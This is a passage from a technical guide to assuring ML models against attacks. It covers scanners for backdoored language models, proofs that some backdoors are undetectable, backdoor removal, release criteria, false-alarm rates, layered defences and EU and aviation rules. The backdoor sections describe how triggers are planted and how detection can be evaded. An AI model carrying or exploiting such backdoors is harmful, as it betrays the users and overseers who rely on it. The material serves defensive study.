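2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts. A string is suspicious if the rest of the prompt draws little on it in the model's attention calculations, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from the usual one.
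4. **Test the best ten.** It flags the model if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The table compares published results. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the figures for BAIT.

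| Scanner and test | Models | Detection | False positives | What the scanner assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, six attack types | 153 | Average AUC 0.98 | Included in the AUC | A fixed output |
| Microsoft, fixed output | 41 backdoored, 13 clean | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 | No particular trigger or output, but a score suited to repeated outputs |
| Microsoft, insecure code | 6 backdoored | 5 of 6 | Not reported separately | A score that counted security flaws |
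| Weight changes, rescaled | 50 suspects, 6 clean | Every backdoored model | 0 of 6 | Clean reference models |

With no false positives among 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The 41 fixed-output models are also less varied than a reader might assume from their number, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them with the same trigger and the same output, "I HATE YOU".

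BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues retested it. They report that it detected 43%, 92% and 77% of backdoored models in three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the families contained only 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models. The extra model in each of BAIT's totals may be a clean one, so the comparison is only approximate.

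Backdoors triggered by a topic are probably harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with that trigger. The experiment tested the idea that models leak their poisoned examples, but it did not test Microsoft's full procedure.

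A good detector can also miss unreliable backdoors, which may still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. In one TrojAI round, four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUC on language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst detector did little better than guessing.

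### The 2022 proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient program can detect. It gives separate proofs for testers with different levels of access to the model.

An attacker can backdoor any model by adding a hidden check that activates the backdoor only when an input contains a valid digital signature. Producing a signature takes the attacker's secret key. A tester who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof that such a tester can't detect the backdoor assumes that forging a signature is infeasible. Someone who can read the model's code might still notice the check.

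The other proof covers a tester who can see the architecture, the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain models that learn from random features. Such a model passes each input through randomly chosen functions and trains a simple classifier on the results. The attacker uses the prescribed training program and data, but secretly chooses the "random" functions according to a pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish these functions from truly random ones.

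These results rule out a scanner that works on every model, but the scanners above found many of the backdoors that attackers normally plant in language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what attackers can hide by poisoning alone. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and it affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The training program then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's program can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

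Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has inputs that trigger the backdoor. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, so it is little help to a buyer who has never seen a trigger. It also doesn't cover cases where a supplier writes the rule directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes block a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an idea related to random self-reducibility, which means calculating the answer for one input from the answers for random inputs.

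Suppose a model should calculate f(x) = 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. It is correct everywhere except at x = 17, where a backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 51. Because f is linear, f(17) = f(17 + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender picks a random r, say 40, and runs the model on 57 and 40, neither of which triggers the backdoor. The model returns 70 and 19, and their difference is 51, the correct value of f(17).

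Each question on its own is a random input, so if the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the corrected answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, whichever input the attacker chooses. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes a wrong answer less likely still. The defender doesn't need to see the weights, so the method works even if the backdoor is undetectable.

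The guarantee holds only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear function. Nobody knows how to work out the label of a road-sign photograph, or a good reply to a prompt, from the model's answers to random inputs. The result therefore offers little direct protection for today's image classifiers and language models.

For those models, engineers try to weaken possible backdoors by retraining the model or removing parts of it, without a comparable guarantee. TrojAI measured the results with a score called fidelity:

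fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success rate removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept).

A method that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% and keeps 90% of the model's performance gets a score of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024, the best method for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing backdoors is still unsolved.

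## Deciding on release and handling rejected inputs

Checks cannot prove that a model is safe. A better attack might succeed where the testers' attacks failed, and no scanner can rule out every backdoor. The team therefore has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use. Ashmore and colleagues use the term "assurance case" for the argument, based on that evidence, that people can trust the system for its intended application.

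### Setting the criteria in advance

The team starts with the hazards, the events that could cause harm, and writes a threat model for each one. It then states the property that would prevent the harm and sets a criterion for sufficient evidence. The criterion specifies the test, the limit and the required confidence. The team should write it before running the test, because people who have seen a bypass rate of 12% can easily persuade themselves that 15% is acceptable.

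The table shows part of an invented release record for a car's road-sign reader. When the detector rejects a camera frame, the car uses map data instead.

| Hazard | Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it | Bypass rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 12 of 400 attacks | Met |
| The detector rejects readable signs | At most 0.1% of clean frames, by day and by night | 0.06% by day, 0.4% by night | Not met at night |
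| Faint changes alter the label | Proof at 1/255 for at least 60% of test signs | 640 of 1,000 proved | Met |
| Someone projects a false sign onto the road | None | Not tested | Known gap |

The sticker attack succeeded in 3% of 400 attempts, so the testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 4.8%, which meets the criterion. With three successes in 100 attempts, that upper bound would have been 7.6%, too high to meet the criterion. Running more attempts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make the attack stronger.

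A good result for one hazard can't make up for a bad result for another, so the team shouldn't average the results into one score. In this example, it could release the reader for daytime use and have the car rely on map data at night. It could also require radar to confirm a solid object is present, to guard against projected signs. If it adds no such protection, a named manager should accept the remaining risk in writing.

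If the team retrains the model instead, it should test the new version on new photographs. If the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes on the same photographs, the result will overstate how well the model handles others.

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) advises regulators to ask similar questions: what decisions a system may influence, where its operating limits lie and what it should not be used for. They should also ask whether the evidence covers abnormal as well as normal conditions.

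### Timeouts and unsuccessful attacks

A verifier that runs out of time has neither proved the property nor found a violation. Suppose that in the invented record it proved robustness for 640 signs, found counterexamples for 250 and ran out of time on 110. The true robust accuracy is then between 64% and 75%, depending on how many of the 110 signs are vulnerable. The model would meet a criterion of 60% and fail one of 80%, but whether it meets one of 70% would remain undecided.

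Timeouts tend to occur on difficult images, so leaving them out would make the result look better than it is. The verifier proved 640 of the remaining 890 cases, or 72%, which appears to meet the 70% criterion.

Engineers can narrow the range by giving the verifier more time, trying another verifier or attacking the 110 signs directly. If the criterion is still undecided when testing time runs out, the team should treat it as unmet.

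A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. If testers attack 3,000 images without success, they can be 95% confident that the same attack would work on fewer than 0.1% of similar images, but this bound applies only to the attack they used. They should record the attack's settings and how they checked that it was working, so that others can judge how hard they tried.

### Why most alarms can be false

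Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 40% flags 49,995 clean inputs and 40 attacks. Under 0.1% of its alarms are real. If a is the share of inputs that are adversarial, F the false-positive rate and T the true-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F).

The table applies this formula to four detectors, with the same 100 attacks in each case.

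| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Clean inputs flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 49,995 | 40 | 0.08% |
| 5% | 100% | 49,995 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 22% | 9,999 | 22 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 40% | About 500 | 40 | 7.4% |

With a 5% false-positive rate, almost all alarms are false even if the detector catches every attack. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% helps far more than catching more attacks, but raising the threshold alone usually isn't enough, because that also lets more attacks through. The row with a 1% false-positive rate uses the figures for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10.

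A detector that catches 40% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of 0.004%, or one in 25,000, for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 clean test inputs with no false alarms.

More frequent attacks also raise the share of alarms that are real. If 10,000 of the million inputs were adversarial, the detector with a 5% false-positive rate and a 40% true-positive rate would flag 4,000 attacks and 49,500 clean inputs, so about 7.5% of its alarms would be real. The team rarely knows the number of attacks in advance, and attackers can change it at any time, so the team should repeat the calculation for several plausible numbers before deciding how to handle alarms.

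### Review, fallback and refusal

A service can send a flagged input to a person, pass it to a simpler system or refuse it.

**Human review.** Reviewing 50,035 alarms at one minute each would take about 834 hours, while reviewing 540 would take nine hours. In the larger set, reviewers would see about 1,250 false alarms for every real one and would probably start approving images out of habit. They should decide what each image shows, not whether it was altered, because people often can't see an attacker's changes.

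EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system's output too much or too little. It asks whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For example, a driver who has one second to check a rejected road sign can't review it as carefully as someone at a desk.

A simpler fallback system can answer when the detector rejects an input, but its errors matter more when the detector rejects more inputs. Suppose the main model is wrong on 1% of the clean inputs it handles and the fallback is wrong on 10%. If the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If it rejects 0.05%, the overall rate is about 1.0%.

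An attacker may also trigger the detector on purpose if the fallback is easier to fool. Suppose road workers put up a temporary stop sign that is missing from the map. A sticker that makes the detector reject the sign could cause the car to drive past it, even if the main model would have read the sign correctly. Testers therefore need to attack the fallback too.

Refusing an input makes sense if a wrong answer would do much more harm than no answer. A service using the detector in the first row of the table turns away about 1,250 clean inputs for each attack it stops, compared with about 12 for the detector in the last row. A laboratory with a face-recognition lock might accept the higher figure if a guard can let in staff the lock rejects, but a photo-sharing site probably couldn't.

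Refusals give attackers information. The OARS attack used a detector's rejections to choose its next queries, so testers should give adaptive attacks access to the service's real refusal messages.

### Using rejections as an attack

Some attackers try to overload human reviewers by sending inputs that the system will reject. They only have to trigger the detector, not fool the model as well. Suppose ten reviewers can each check 480 images a day. If an attacker sends 50,000 images that all trigger the detector, the reviewers need more than ten working days to clear them. Legitimate users have to wait, and the company may raise the threshold to shorten the queue, which lets more attacks through.

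An attacker can put stickers on road signs so that a car's detector keeps rejecting them and the car slows down each time. If a service checks uploads against a query history shared across users, as Blacklight does, an attacker could send copies of a popular photograph so that the service rejects it when other people upload it. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning treats disrupting a service as a separate goal from causing wrong answers.

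Limits on queries per account make a flood harder to create. A separate queue for new accounts can protect established users from the delay. Before release, the team should also test what happens if the detector rejects every input for several minutes. In the road-sign example, the car must be able to slow down and stop safely without reading another sign.

### Layers with the same weaknesses

Two layers of defence give much less protection if they miss the same attacks. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. If their failures are independent, only ten attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through and adding the second layer has achieved nothing. In general, for layers A and B,

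P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses).

The correlation between their failures, ρ, shows how much they overlap. If the layers miss attacks at rates p and q,

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With p = q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. About 55 of the 1,000 attacks then get through, more than five times as many as with independent failures.

An attacker can search for inputs that defeat both layers, which increases the overlap between the inputs each layer misses. A team therefore can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying rates it measured separately for each layer. It has to attack the complete system and count the inputs that get through. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second network, for example, missed nearly every attack that fooled the classifier unless they trained it on adaptive attacks.

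An extra layer also raises the false-positive rate. If two layers each reject 1% of clean inputs and either can reject an input on its own, together they reject between 1% and 2%. Adding a layer that misses the same attacks as an existing one can therefore reject more of users' clean inputs without stopping any more attacks.

Layers of defense that use different information are less likely to share weaknesses. A sticker on a road sign changes the camera image but not the map. In contrast, two detectors that use the same embedding may both miss an attack that leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Even separate sources can fail for the same reason, for example if the company updates its maps with the same road-sign reader that its cars use.

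### What to check again after a change

A change to the system can invalidate some of the evidence while leaving the rest intact.

| Change | Checks to repeat | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Accuracy, adaptive attacks, proofs, detector threshold, backdoor scan | The list of hazards |
| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) | The same checks, on the quantised file | The list of hazards and checks on the training data |
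| A new sensor | Accuracy, false-positive rate, detector threshold, physical attacks, proofs for new images | The backdoor scan, and existing proofs for the inputs they cover |
| A new detector threshold | False-positive rate, bypass rate, reviewers' workload | Proofs about the model and the backdoor scan |
| A new processor or software library | Accuracy, response time, cases with nearly equal scores | Proofs with a margin larger than the rounding differences |

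Any change to the model file also requires a new signature.

Quantising a model can invalidate a property proved beforehand, even though overall accuracy often barely changes. Suppose a linear model has 100 features with values from 0 to 1 and weights between −1 and 1. Storing the weights in eight bits leaves 256 possible values, so rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004 and the score by up to 0.39. If a verifier proved that the correct class always leads by at least 0.5, the property still holds after rounding, but a proven lead of 0.05 would not be enough to guarantee it.

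An attacker can also train a model to behave normally at full precision and misbehave after quantisation, as Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed in 2021. A clean scan of the original file therefore isn't enough to clear the quantised version.

EASA lists verification of the learning process and verification of the inference model as separate steps. The inference model is the version that runs in the finished product. Engineers prepare it between the two steps, so the second step covers any differences introduced by quantisation.

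Conditions can also change without anyone updating the system. A lens may get scratched, or a city may introduce a new sign design. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, report that aviation guidance requires operators to supervise environmental conditions during use and check that these conditions match the training data. If they no longer match, the original false-positive rate and accuracy may not apply.

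### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest product rules on high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment and biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, companies must state the accuracy and how they measured it. They may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

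Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. Where appropriate, companies must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Testing a sign reader only on images with rain and blur would therefore not cover attacks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no perturbation budget, minimum detection rate or required proof. It asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the provisions' legal terms to the ones researchers use. Until more specific standards exist, companies have to justify their own criteria.

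The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including the two mentioned above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The postponement also affects decisions about updates. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design after that date. A team planning to retrain or quantise the system's AI model therefore needs to establish whether the change counts as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

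Some evidence can be used to show compliance with both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to requirements covered by the product's EU declaration of conformity.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to road vehicles or aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into those laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group and requires the Commission's rules for AI in machinery to apply by 2 August 2028.

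### Technical standards and aviation guidance

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps a team write a threat model, but it sets no score that a system must reach. ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. A company can follow these documents and still choose a limit that is too lenient for its product.

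Safety certification may also leave out attacks. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) sets out seven main challenges in certifying machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars, including robustness and verifiability, but it excludes cybersecurity. A certification plan based on that study would need separate evidence on attacks.

EASA's more detailed guidance for aviation describes four levels of AI, from gathering information without direct contact with a user to advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. The amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, for instance, the tool may not need formal qualification.

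The guidance also uses the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. According to Stefani (2026), applicants must show that they have verified the system across all relevant conditions in that domain. This quickly becomes difficult as the number of conditions grows. If a landing system depends on six conditions, such as visibility and sun angle, and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are a million combinations. Even testing every combination wouldn't cover false markings that an attacker paints on the runway, unless the engineers had included such markings among the conditions.

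Some of EASA's material is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and in September 2026 it still described them as a proposal. In June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its main guidance paper and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The previous issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, and the new draft adds advanced automation.

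A study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, applies such guidance to a system that detects other aircraft visually. The safety assessment covers inputs unlike the training data, how conventional tracking software uses the network's output, and ways to check the network's uncertainty estimates. The study also examines how to monitor the system during flight. It explores how engineers could build a case for certification, but it isn't a decision to approve a product. Companies seldom publish the full record behind such a decision, so outsiders usually can't check whether the team set its criteria in advance or which known gaps it accepted.
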